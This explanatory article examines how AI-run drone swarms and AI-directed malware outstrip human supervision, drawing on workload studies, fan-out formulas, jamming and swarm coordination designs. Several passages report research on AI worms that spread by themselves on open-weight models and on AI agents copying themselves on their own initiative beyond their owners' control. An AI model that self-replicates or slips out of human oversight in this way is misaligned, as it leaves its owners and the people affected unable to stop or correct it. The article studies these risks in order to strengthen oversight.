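# Drone swarms and malware run by AI, and the limits of human monitoring

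## Two reasons human control can fail

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned aircraft that share information and divide work among themselves, with software determining which aircraft flies where. "Swarm" can also mean a group of programs that cooperate in the same way. Malware is software written to spy on, damage or take over computers without their owners' consent. Armies mostly deal with drones and computer security teams with malware, but both technologies pose the same two problems for human control when artificial intelligence (AI) directs them. AI can run more drones, or more copies of a piece of malware, than people can watch, and it can run them in places that human orders don't reach.

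In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued that AI could control robots and malware in ways that people could not manage by hand, for two reasons. First, a swarm attack can involve so many drones that "no team of humans could realistically choose the flight path of each drone". Second, people may have no reliable link to the system. Their example is Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, which could not receive commands once it was on computers with no outside connection. They also mentioned underwater vehicles and vehicles near signal jammers, which are transmitters that drown out a radio link.

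Brundage and colleagues discuss new threats from AI in terms of what attackers stand to gain. An attack that needs a thousand pilots, or a radio link through seawater, will probably not happen, but it might if AI removes that need. The same change affects anyone who owns such machines. A person who steers a drone by hand also sees what it does, but when software takes over the steering, watching the drone is no longer part of the job. Brundage and colleagues do not make this point, but it follows from their examples.

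Their forecast covered only technology that existed in 2018 or seemed plausible within five years, although the US military had already flown 103 small Perdix drones as one swarm in October 2016, according to Centrum.cz's *Sestřelit jeden nestačí. Roje dronů ukazují děsivou podobu války budoucnosti*. Since then, the US military research agency DARPA has run a swarm experiment with more than 300 air and ground robots. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built self-spreading malware directed by an AI model and tested it on an isolated network.

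### Numbers, contact and speed

A teacher who takes thirty pupils to a museum can send them all to the dinosaur hall with one sentence, but has to look at each pupil to know what they are all doing there. The difficulty is purely one of attention, not communication, since every pupil can hear the teacher.

The same arithmetic applies to drones. If checking one drone (where it is, what its camera shows, whether it is heading for the right thing) takes an operator ten seconds, a round of ten drones takes less than two minutes. A round of a hundred takes almost seventeen minutes, and a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers more than 16 kilometres between checks. The ten seconds are an illustrative assumption, but with shorter checks the operator would still fall behind, just at a larger number of drones. More staff would help, but their number would have to grow in proportion to the number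 of drones. Software that selects which drones to check would help more, though the operator would then depend on it to select the right ones.

Human control can also fail because the operator cannot contact the drone or malware, a problem that extra staff do not solve. Operators send orders over a link called the command channel. For a drone, this is usually a radio link. Malware typically uses the victim's own internet connection to "call home", as Brundage and colleagues put it, to a server that the attacker runs. It cannot do this from behind an air gap. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes an air gap as the separation of a computer or network from all outside networks, so that data crosses only when someone carries it over on a USB stick or similar device.

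People cannot direct a machine they cannot contact, even if it is the only one they have to watch and they have hours to watch it. They are like a homeowner on a long flight with no phone connection. If a pipe bursts, the house-sitter has only the instructions the homeowner left. Often the homeowner will not even know about the pipe, because a broken link tends to stop reports as well as orders. People therefore have to control such a machine through limits they set before it leaves. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that worked within limits of this kind. It chose a target and bombed it, but it relied on a map that people had drawn. A map still applies after the radio fails, but it does not show anything that has changed since it was drawn.

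Speed is a third limit, which the 2018 paragraph does not name. Brundage and colleagues come close elsewhere, where they list robots "cooperating at machine speed" among possible attacks and exclude from their scope conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons keep getting faster. Even a person with only one machine to watch and a working link to it can be too slow to intervene. Similarly, a driving instructor with one pupil and a second brake pedal cannot prevent some collisions because they happen before the instructor can brake.

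Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of C-RAM, an automatic gun that the United States deployed at its bases in Iraq to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator can veto the gun's decision, but the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, put the time available at half a second and added that few operators care to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch links this reluctance to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. A very short window leaves operators little time to act and almost none to work out whether they have a reason to.

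Malware can also spread faster than people can respond. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, and under favourable conditions a single one can infect thousands of machines within minutes, according to IEEE, the engineers' association. (A virus, as the US standards institute defines it in NIST's *virus*, spreads by attaching itself to other programs, which a worm does not need to do. Brundage and colleagues call Stuxnet a virus in one place and a worm in another.) Numbers also limit human monitoring of a fast worm, because more machines need inspecting while someone is still checking the first.

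### Command and supervision

The museum example involves both command and supervision, which are easy to confuse. Command means telling machines what to achieve, and one order can cover many of them. Supervision means watching what they do closely enough, and soon enough, to correct or stop them. Commanding a hundred drones takes an operator about as much effort as commanding ten, but supervising them takes more effort with every drone added.

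Announcements about swarms usually focus on command. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, reports that the British Army has experimented for eight weeks with a swarm of eight drones. In the same report, Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters defines true swarms as groups of robots "commanded as collaborative groups". The Pentagon describes its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator as software that lets "a single operator" command a mixed fleet, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, cited here only for its quotation of the Pentagon. Centrum.cz notes that the number of operators need not grow as fast as the number of robots if each extra robot does not need an extra person with a controller. But the few operators who can command a swarm may not know what each robot is doing.

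How closely people need to supervise individual machines depends on how much harm one machine can do, and a single weapon or piece of malware can do a lot. Supervising a group as a whole works well when single failures do little harm or show up in the group's behaviour. A shepherd can watch the flock rather than each sheep, and a factory manager can rely on samples and alarms. A camera drone that wanders off is a small loss. But if one armed drone in a swarm of a hundred mistakes a bus for a military truck, it can attack the bus while the other ninety-nine appear normal to the operator.

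Brundage and colleagues warn that robots with identical AI systems, faced with the same stimuli, could all fail at once. Checking a sample of the machines is a good way to find a fault they all share, since any of them will reveal it, but the others may have acted on it by the time it is found.

Full human control requires both command and supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. Its ten principles for managing AI agents list interruptibility and human oversight separately, which seems right. A stop mechanism, often called a kill switch, is any means of ending an operation under way. Ordering an entire swarm to stop is an act of command, and it is easy if the channel works. Supervision is needed to know when to give that order,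 or which three drones out of a hundred to stop if stopping all of them would wreck the mission or drop them on a town. When a swarm is too large to watch, the operator can stop it but doesn't know when to do so. When machines are beyond contact, the operator may learn of a failure from the news but have no way to stop them.

Specialists describe a person's role in terms of a "loop" of decisions. A machine with a person in the loop needs approval for each act, while one with a person on the loop acts by itself as someone watches and can intervene. Human Rights Watch uses both terms for weapons, and adds "out of the loop" for those that select targets and use force with no human input.

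If an overloaded operator must approve every act, requests pile up and the machines wait. This is safe but slow, and it puts the operator under pressure to approve without looking. If the operator only watches, the machines don't wait, and whatever the operator misses goes ahead. The difference is greater when the communication link fails. A machine that strictly requires approval can do nothing further, while one that was only being watched carries on without its operator.

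Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is nominally on the loop but supervises so little that it makes no practical difference. The US Department of Defense also classes supervised weapons as autonomous, however good the supervision is. Its definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, including weapons whose operators can override them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The loop terms are mostly analysts' vocabulary. Before the 2023 update, the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in US defence policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

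### Careless owners and malicious users

Whether a loss of supervision counts as a failure depends on who is running the machines. It is a failure for an army whose operators can't keep up with its drone swarm, or a company that starts more AI agents than its staff can follow, because both wanted to supervise their machines. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which plans and acts over many steps. Bengio and colleagues include "little to no human oversight" in their definition, so agents are meant to work with limited supervision. These owners hold the passwords and the command channel, and they would use a stop mechanism if they knew they needed it. Better displays, fewer machines per person and sensible limits set in advance all help them, and they have reason to pay for these things.

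An attacker may never have wanted to supervise the attack. Someone who releases a worm to do damage wherever it lands has little interest in what each copy does. Attackers may still want to give orders, to pick a target or collect a ransom, but they need only a few. Victims can't use a stop mechanism that only the attacker can operate, so someone else has to end the attack.

If malware queries a commercial model, the company that runs the model can refuse to answer or close the account. Developers can't do this with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them without the developer. Guan and colleagues built their worm on such a model. The worm ran on the machines it had taken over, and they concluded that an AI provider's refusals and usage limits are irrelevant to malware of this type.

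Brundage and colleagues considered only people who set out to do harm, so their paragraph covers half of the problem. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) covers more, with one threat model for worms that people release on purpose and another for AI agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The owner of such an agent presumably would not have intended it to replicate, so this second case is closer to carelessness than to malice. The paper treats it as the harder case to bring about and says that current systems may lack any lasting motivation to replicate.

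The two situations can also overlap. Brundage and colleagues imagine an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, leading to large-scale friendly fire or the targeting of civilians. The owner is careless at worst, but the intruder gains the owner's power to move a hundred machines with one order. An owner who supervises poorly may take some time to notice that the orders come from someone else.

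An attacker can also lose control. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built depends less on a central command server, because infected machines with suitable processors can do the reasoning for later copies. If it spread widely enough, it might keep running after its author had gone. This is an inference from a laboratory network that the researchers deliberately left vulnerable, and nobody has shown it in the wild. Defenders could still interrupt the worm's spread without the author's cooperation by isolating infected machines, revoking stolen passwords and patching software.

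## How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can operate before performance drops. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, define it through two durations, following a proposal that Olsen and Goodrich made in 2003. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with one robot. Neglect time is how long the robot can then work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. The formula is:

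fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

After dealing with one drone, an operator is free for that drone's neglect time. Each other drone takes up one interaction time, so the number of others that fit in is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. The operator can therefore supervise that number of drones plus one, the first drone.

Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 110 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While it flies, the operator can attend to eleven others, so the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can run, is (110 + 10) / 10 = 12. With a thirteenth drone, every drone would wait 10 seconds for attention in each round. To run 100 drones, the operator would need each one to fly alone for 990 seconds, or sixteen and a half minutes. If the drones could still fly alone for only 110 seconds, the operator would have to deal with each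 one in about 1.1 seconds.

The formula gives an optimistic estimate because it assumes that the machines are identical and need attention one at a time, and that the operator loses no time switching between them. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) calculates a fan-out of 10.6 for simulated drones inspecting buildings, but describes this as an upper bound. Outside a simulator, radio delays and poor video would make each interaction longer, and the drones would probably need help more often.

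An operator can supervise more drones by giving orders to teams instead of single drones. If a ten-second order covers a team of ten, and the team can work for 110 seconds before it needs another, the operator can handle twelve teams, or 120 drones. Taranta and colleagues explain that the effort of commanding robots grows in proportion to their number when they work independently, and faster when the operator has to coordinate them. For example, when two robots push a box by its corners, the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. If software coordinates the robots, the operator needs to give only one order.

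*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a swarm whose user marks areas of interest on a tablet. The robots then divide the search among themselves, partly so that the user doesn't have to supervise them constantly. Taranta and colleagues, who built a swarm at the defence company Northrop Grumman, report that in November 2021 one user controlled 174 air and ground robots with high-level orders.

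A long neglect time makes drones easier to command but can make them harder to supervise. A drone with a full battery and a clear path may circle the wrong building for fifteen minutes without needing help. An operator who checks it only when it needs help could miss the mistake that whole time.

### The work of checking

The workload from checking is easy to estimate. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 100 drones each raise one decision every five minutes, such as whether the vehicle in a camera picture is the one the operator wants to follow, and that a person needs 12 seconds to decide. The drones then raise 20 decisions a minute, which take 240 seconds to make and so fill all of four people's time. One person could keep up with 25 drones. The fan-out formula gives the same answer, since each drone runs for 288 seconds between decisions and (288 + 12) / 12 = 25.

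Four people would not be enough in practice, because decisions arrive in bursts. Several drones may find vehicles on the same road at once, and a team with no spare time can never clear the backlog. If each person is to be busy no more than 70% of the time, supervising the hundred drones takes six people.

Sending out ten drones with one order doesn't reduce the work of reviewing their pictures, since each drone still returns its own set. The operator saves work only when one decision can cover the whole group, such as giving ten drones permission to enter an area. Deciding whether a vehicle is a bus or a military truck has to be done separately for each vehicle.

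If an army assigned only one person to those hundred drones, that person would have to make each decision in three seconds instead of twelve, or leave three-quarters of the decisions waiting or unchecked.

### From eight robots to a hundred

Early research suggested that people reach their limit quickly. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people assigned goals to simulated robots during a search. The benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. The experimenters suspected that this plateau depended heavily on the task, and later work supports them.

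Shahrokhi and colleagues found a task with no such plateau. In their online games, thousands of people steered simulated particles that all moved in the same direction in response to one shared signal. In one game, players used between 1 and 500 particles to push a block through an S-shaped maze. They were fastest with about 130 and slowed only gradually as the number rose to 500. Because one signal moves every particle, adding particles gives the player no more steering to do, so this is close to a pure case of command.

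In another game, players pushed a block with 100 particles, and the researchers varied how the game displayed the swarm. Players who saw only the swarm's average position finished faster than those who saw every particle. Players who saw an outline drawn around the outermost particles were slowest. Early testers found the outline confusing and irritating because a single particle stuck behind an obstacle would stretch it out of shape.

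It makes sense to hide stray particles from someone who only wants to move a block, because they are a nuisance. But a person supervising armed drones needs to see a stray, and the swarm's average position would show almost nothing about it. The best display for commanding a swarm may therefore be a poor one for supervising it, although the players in this game had no reason to look for strays, and Shahrokhi and colleagues did not test whether they could find them.

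The best evidence with real robots comes from OFFSET, the DARPA programme behind the swarm experiments with several hundred robots. Raytheon BBN led one of its two main teams. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) says this team aimed to let a single operator "deploy and monitor" up to 250 vehicles, though it had 183 by the final exercise. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the two people who took turns commanding this swarm at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021.

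The commander sat in a building out of sight of the swarm and wore a virtual reality headset that showed the training ground as a three-dimensional map. The commander used a menu to choose tactics such as surveying the outside of a building. Software could then pick suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. She added that nobody could drive that many vehicles individually.

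On the main days of the study, the swarm had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that looked much the same to the commander. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm used these data to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. There were 12,181 usable estimates from twelve shifts, four of which used only simulated vehicles because of rain. Of these estimates, 377, or about 3%, were in the overload range, and they occurred in eight of the shifts. The missions nevertheless succeeded, and Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of this size.

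That is an impressive result for command, since the largest comparable effort before the programme that Taranta and colleagues mention was a swarm of fifty aircraft under a team of two. But both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, so a soldier with a few weeks of training might do worse. They also had colleagues in the field who watched for safety problems and changed the batteries.

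The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload. They instead used an average value from a model of a different supervision task. As a result, their estimates did not include minute-to-minute changes in visual workload, which probably matters most when watching a hundred robots.

### Catching a wrong act

The busiest shift took place on 16 November, when the commander launched as many of the 91 physical vehicles as possible in front of visitors. The study's highest workload estimate came seven minutes into that shift, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck above the launch area, and whether the ones coming back had finished their tasks or been defeated by simulated enemies. The longest period of overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles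 were still active and how many needed new batteries.

So both peaks came while the commander was mainly supervising, although the study is mostly cited for its findings about command. This is weak evidence, because giving orders also pushed the commander into overload several times that morning. Adams and colleagues also note that stress and fatigue probably inflated the estimates. Still, counting the working vehicles was about the simplest task a supervisor could have, and it coincided with more than three minutes of overload.

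A mission can succeed even if the supervisor misses individual mistakes. When a swarm surveys a building, one drone may photograph the wrong wall while another covers the right one, so the commander still gets a complete survey. Robots in the Raytheon team's swarm could also take over automatically from others whose batteries ran low. This redundancy is one of the main attractions of a swarm, but it makes it hard to tell from the overall result what each robot did. Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload but did not measure how many errors the commander noticed.

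The exercise also gave the robots few chances to misidentify people or objects, the error that matters most with weapons. DARPA used printed tags to represent hostile fighters, civilians and objects of interest. The robots' cameras could read these tags easily, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table instead of having to tell whether a man was carrying a rifle or a spade. The commander therefore had few doubtful identifications to check, whereas an operator in a real city would have many.

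*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to supervision. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map in a flock. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and viewers had to pick its colour from four options. Sixteen people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, whose size changed by at most two drones between clips. Another eighteen watched swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to sixteen.

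Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight drones at once, viewers were less accurate than with a swarm that had been that size throughout, and when it shrank by eight, accuracy rose. After small reductions, viewers tended to rate their workload higher than the new number of drones would explain, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger swarm. This effect disappeared with larger changes, and Hunt and colleagues interpret its disappearance as a kind of mental reset.

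The number of drones an operator supervises can grow suddenly. If one of two operators falls ill or loses a radio link, the other may go from twelve drones to twenty-four in a moment. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually where possible, which it seldom is in an emergency. They also argue that fan-out varies with the task, the display and the behaviour of the swarm.

The people watching these clips knew that exactly one drone would vanish within seconds in each one, whereas real supervisors don't know whether anything will go wrong during a shift. They need vigilance, the ability to stay attentive for long periods when little happens. Hunt and colleagues point out that too little work can harm vigilance, so giving an operator fewer drones is not always safer. The lowest workload estimate for the commanders at Fort Campbell was 28.71, above the threshold of 25 for having too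 little to do, but they were running a crowded exercise rather than a quiet patrol.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described two related problems in 1995. Endsley and Kiris described the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people whose machines do most of the work become less engaged and then struggle to step in at the right time. Sarter and Woods examined mode error, in which an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. For example, an operator might believe that a drone is holding its position when it has resumed its mission. Xu and colleagues cite both problems as reasons why switching between watching a drone and flying it is so demanding.

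Over-trust makes this worse. The bias that Human Rights Watch found in operators of an automatic gun would be even harder to resist with a large swarm. If the software's recommendation is wrong once in a thousand times, the hundred drones that produce 20 decisions a minute will generate a wrong one about every 50 minutes. An operator who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time, and may look faster and more competent than a colleague who checks. Both will also have seen hundreds of good recommendations just before the bad one, so they will have good reason to trust the software and be poorly prepared to catch its mistake.

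None of the swarm experiments described here measured this danger directly. Hunt and colleagues used seven-second clips, and the commanders at Fort Campbell worked for up to three and a half hours but were busy throughout. It is therefore still unknown how well a person can spot a rare wrong act by one drone in a hundred, late in a long and uneventful shift. There is little reason to expect them to do better than people in a short test who know what to look for.

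### Whether better displays would solve it

Better design might eventually let one person follow individual drones. People once thought one person could supervise only about eight robots, and better software and displays have since raised that limit beyond a hundred. FleetScape is a good test of whether design can also solve the problem of following individual drones, because Xu and colleagues designed it for supervision and measured how much its users knew about individual drones as well as about the mission.

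The system shows a miniature city in a mixed reality headset, which adds computer images to the user's view of the room. Small models of the drones move between the buildings. The headset also shows a flat map and a board that lists each drone's status. The user can zoom in on one drone, fly it by hand or change its route while the others continue by themselves. Six experienced pilots used the system to inspect five simulated buildings in seven-minute sessions, with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was going on.

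| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet (calculated) | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Pilots' rating of their workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

With fifteen drones, the pilots covered more than twice as many inspection points as with five and knew almost as much about the progress of the mission, but they knew much less about the drones. The inspection results alone would suggest that one pilot can handle fifteen drones, but someone worried about a collision would prefer five. Six pilots are too few for precise figures, and the small difference between ten and fifteen drones may be chance. But the drop between five and ten is large and matches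 what the pilots said. One called five comfortable and ten a stretch, and would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

The pilots improved routes and intervened by hand when they had five drones, but with fifteen, most of them left the drones alone until an alert came up, and so relied on the software to detect problems. The researchers' questions about drone status covered problems the system could detect and display, such as lost satellite positioning and near collisions, but not a drone inspecting the wrong building while its status appeared normal. The pilots' scores on these questions therefore probably overstate how well they would have caught such a mistake.

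Better displays can speed up supervision. If a clearer picture let an operator make each decision in 3 seconds instead of 12, one person could keep up with the hundred drones from the earlier example instead of 25. But two hundred drones would still need two people. The pilots suggested grouping the drones by building, the way players of strategy games group their units. Xu and colleagues think this could help, but warn that drones are hard to group without accounting for each one's state.

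Alerts can partly break the link between the number of drones and the amount of work. If software could reliably settle nine out of ten decisions, the hundred drones would leave a person two decisions a minute, or 24 seconds of work. This depends on the software being reliable, and a drone that confidently mistakes a bus for a truck will not send an alert. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that a model's own confidence has the same blind spots as the model. Their employer sells an alternative in which separate software checks every important action against fixed limits before it happens, while a person can still override it.

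Such checks can cover a thousand drones as easily as ten, and they work well for mistakes that someone can define in advance, such as leaving a permitted area or flying too low. They are much less useful for decisions such as whether a vehicle is a bus, because nobody can write a simple rule for that. People most want a human supervisor for decisions of this kind.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give a commander a hundred simulated drones for several hours and occasionally make one pursue the wrong target while its reported status stayed normal. They could then count how many of these mistakes the commander caught, and how many in time to stop the drone. Repeating this with different fleet sizes would give a fan-out for supervision. It is likely to be far below the hundred or more robots one person can command.

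## How a drone swarm divides its work, with and without contact

One order can direct a hundred drones only if software keeps them from colliding, passes on what each one detects and decides which drone does which job. Without this software, drones take many people to run. Even the smallest can require up to six people to control and maintain it unless it flies a pre-programmed route, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that each American drone currently has at least one trained operator, who directs it constantly during all but the most basic tasks.

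### Formation, shared information and tasks

Each starling in a flock reacts to its neighbours by a few simple rules, and the flock's movement results from these reactions, without a leader or a plan. Engineers can program drones similarly, for instance to keep a minimum distance from the nearest aircraft, match its speed and direction, and stay close to the group. If one drone swerves left around a mast, its neighbours swerve to match it, and then their neighbours do the same. The whole group passes the mast, although most of the drones never detected it. To hold a fixed shape such as a V, each drone keeps a set position relative to another, perhaps ten metres behind it and ten metres to its right.

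In both cases a drone needs to know where its neighbours are. It can work this out from its own camera, or the neighbours can report their positions by radio. Many swarms use a mesh network, in which each drone passes on messages for the others, so a drone too far away for a direct link to the operator can still get a message through. A short message can give the drone's position, battery level and current task, along with a label for anything it has found, such as "truck" with a map reference.

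Even short messages add up as a swarm grows. If every drone repeats every message once so that it reaches the whole group, ten drones make 100 transmissions each time they all report, and a hundred drones make 10,000. Real networks avoid much of this repetition, but in March 2026 some Ukrainian analysts thought mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because mesh networks are hard to scale up, according to The Straits Times. The British defence think tank RUSI is more hopeful. Its paper *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that people once dismissed such tactics because the drones' signals would collide, but that newer software for managing signals has changed this.

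Sharing labels instead of pictures can also mislead the operator. Suppose one drone's software mislabels a bus as a truck and sends that label to nine other drones. The operator's screen may then show ten drones reporting a truck, although only one has had the vehicle on camera.

The simplest way to divide tasks is to fix an order in advance. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has done this for more than twenty years. When an aircraft fires several, the first attacks the target with the highest priority, the second attacks the next, and so on. The Straits Times describes a similar method in which Russia's V2U attack drones identify each other by their coloured wings. A red drone might have the first target and an orange one the second. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over the first target.

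The V2U drones follow each other by sight rather than by radio, so a jammer can't disrupt this part of their coordination, but smoke or a turn at the wrong moment can. If the orange drone loses sight of the red one, it may go for the first target as well. The drone behind orange then moves up too, and the last target in the queue may be left without a drone. An operator who wanted to correct the mistake would need some other way to contact the drones, because the coloured wings can't be used to send orders.

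Drones can divide tasks more flexibly through an auction. Each drone calculates how much of a resource, such as flying time, it would need for a task and sends the figure to the others. The drone with the lowest figure gets the task. If it later crashes, the others can repeat the auction.

### A central controller, a lead drone or neither

Suppose two drones have to photograph a church and a school. Drone A is one minute from the church and two minutes from the school. Drone B is two minutes from the church and six from the school. If A takes the church because it is nearer, B has to fly six minutes to the school. If A takes the school, both drones arrive within two minutes. Finding this plan requires comparing the flight times of both drones.

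A central controller, usually a computer on the ground or in a vehicle, can divide the work easily because every drone reports to it. It needs a working two-way link to each drone. If one link fails, that drone gets no new tasks, and if the controller fails, none of them do. RUSI describes early experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006 that worked partly this way. A ground computer fed data to a small number of drones, which had too little processing power to manage alone, and the flights took weeks to plan. Central control suits a supervisor, however, because all the reports arrive in one place and a stop order can go out from there to every drone.

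A lead drone can instead carry the controller. The operator then needs only one long link, to the leader, while the other drones need short links to it. Short links are harder to jam because the transmitter is close. But if an enemy shoots down the leader, the swarm loses both its controller and its contact with the operator, unless another drone can take over both roles. An error in the leader's information also affects every drone that follows it.

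In fully distributed coordination, each drone runs the same software and communicates mainly with its neighbours, so no single loss stops the group. Nemyx, the swarm software of the drone company Auterion, works partly this way. The drones exchange messages to attack targets in order of priority, and if the swarm loses one, another takes over its target, according to Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, in The Straits Times. Distributed swarms tend to fail in less obvious ways than centrally controlled ones. When messages arrive late, two drones may both take a task, or each may leave it to the other. The operator may also find it harder to work out what went wrong, since no single drone necessarily has all the information.

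Most real systems combine these designs. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, a command vehicle in China's Atlas system can reportedly manage up to 96 drones, but each drone supposedly adjusts its own position in wind and shares information with the rest. Chinese state television compared the operator to a person flying 100 kites on a single string. The comparison fits how the swarm is commanded, because the string pulls all the kites at once. It also suggests that the operator would find it hard to tell which drone had failed.

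### One mission, decision by decision

Auterion has tested five of its drones against a working British tank from the Cold War on a farm in Maryland. The Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson visited the farm, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells her report in Ukrainian. The drones carried chalk in place of explosives. The mission went roughly as follows:

| Stage | What a person decided | What software decided |
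|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Where and when to fly, and with how many drones | Nothing |
| Take-off | To launch, with a small movement of a remote control | How to fly the five drones in a V |
| Choice of target | The tank, and five separate points on it, in the picture from the lead drone's camera | Nothing |
| Order to attack | To attack, by lifting a red cover and pressing one button | Presumably, which drone would go to which point |
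| Last 200 metres | Nothing | How to steer, and how to follow the tank if it moved |

The drones hit the side of the tank one after another, and one of them caught fire. The tank survived.

The same two actions could launch fifty drones and send them to attack, but if each drone had a separate target, a person would have to choose fifty targets and could make a mistake each time. To speed this up, an army could send several drones to one target, which makes sense for a large tank, or let software choose the targets.

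All the human decisions came before the last 200 metres. At an assumed speed of 72 kilometres an hour, a drone would cover that distance in ten seconds.

In January 2026, the company ran a similar test with real warheads at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. One operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets, according to Auterion (2026). The Defense Post's *Auterion Tests One-to-Many Strike With Combat Drone Swarm* reports that the operator set the objectives, while the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach, and kept the drones out of each other's way.

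The Pentagon wants orders to become broader still. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, launched a competition with up to $100 million in awards for the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. This system is meant to turn a commander's spoken or written intentions into instructions for a mixed fleet. DIU (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wanted people to give orders in plain language, covering desired effects, limits, timing and priorities, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

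A plain-language order leaves many details unspecified. If a commander tells a fleet to search the woods north of the road before dark and stay off the farmland, software has to decide which vehicles go, where the woods end and whether an orchard counts as farmland. A person entering the same order through menus would have settled some of these questions, or at least noticed them.

One way to catch misunderstandings is to show the commander a plan first. In February 2026, the software company Scout AI presented an orchestrator called Fury that directed one ground vehicle and several drones. According to Scout AI (2026), the commander stated an objective, Fury wrote a plan, and the commander had to approve it before anything moved. Fury then gave each machine its tasks. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and ordered their next actions. The commander's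 approval applied to the whole fleet but covered only the initial plan, which Fury adjusted as the situation changed. The company said a human operator remained "in the loop for supervision", which is weaker than a requirement to approve each change.

Donovan also asked that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This demand for supervision is much harder to meet than the demand for plain-language orders. The Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), and will publish the competition's results when it ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could work with different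 kinds of vehicle. A lower workload is welcome, but it can also mean that the software no longer shows problems that need attention. The results will be more useful if they include how often operators noticed a vehicle doing the wrong thing.

### Losing the link

A jammer drowns out a radio link most easily when it is close to the receiver, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a drone is 5 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer transmitting at the same power, it receives the jammer's signal 100 times as strongly as the operator's.

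Jamming disrupts a link at the receiving end. A jammer near the drone blocks incoming orders, but the drone's video may still reach the operator, who could see a mistake but not stop it. A jammer near the operator may block the video but let orders through, so the operator could still stop the drone but wouldn't know whether it needed stopping. Some links work only when traffic flows in both directions, so a jammer at either end cuts off both command and supervision.

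Jammers can also block satellite navigation, whose signals are very faint when they reach the ground. A drone that loses contact with its operator often has instructions to fly home, but without satellite navigation it needs another way to find its position, such as comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

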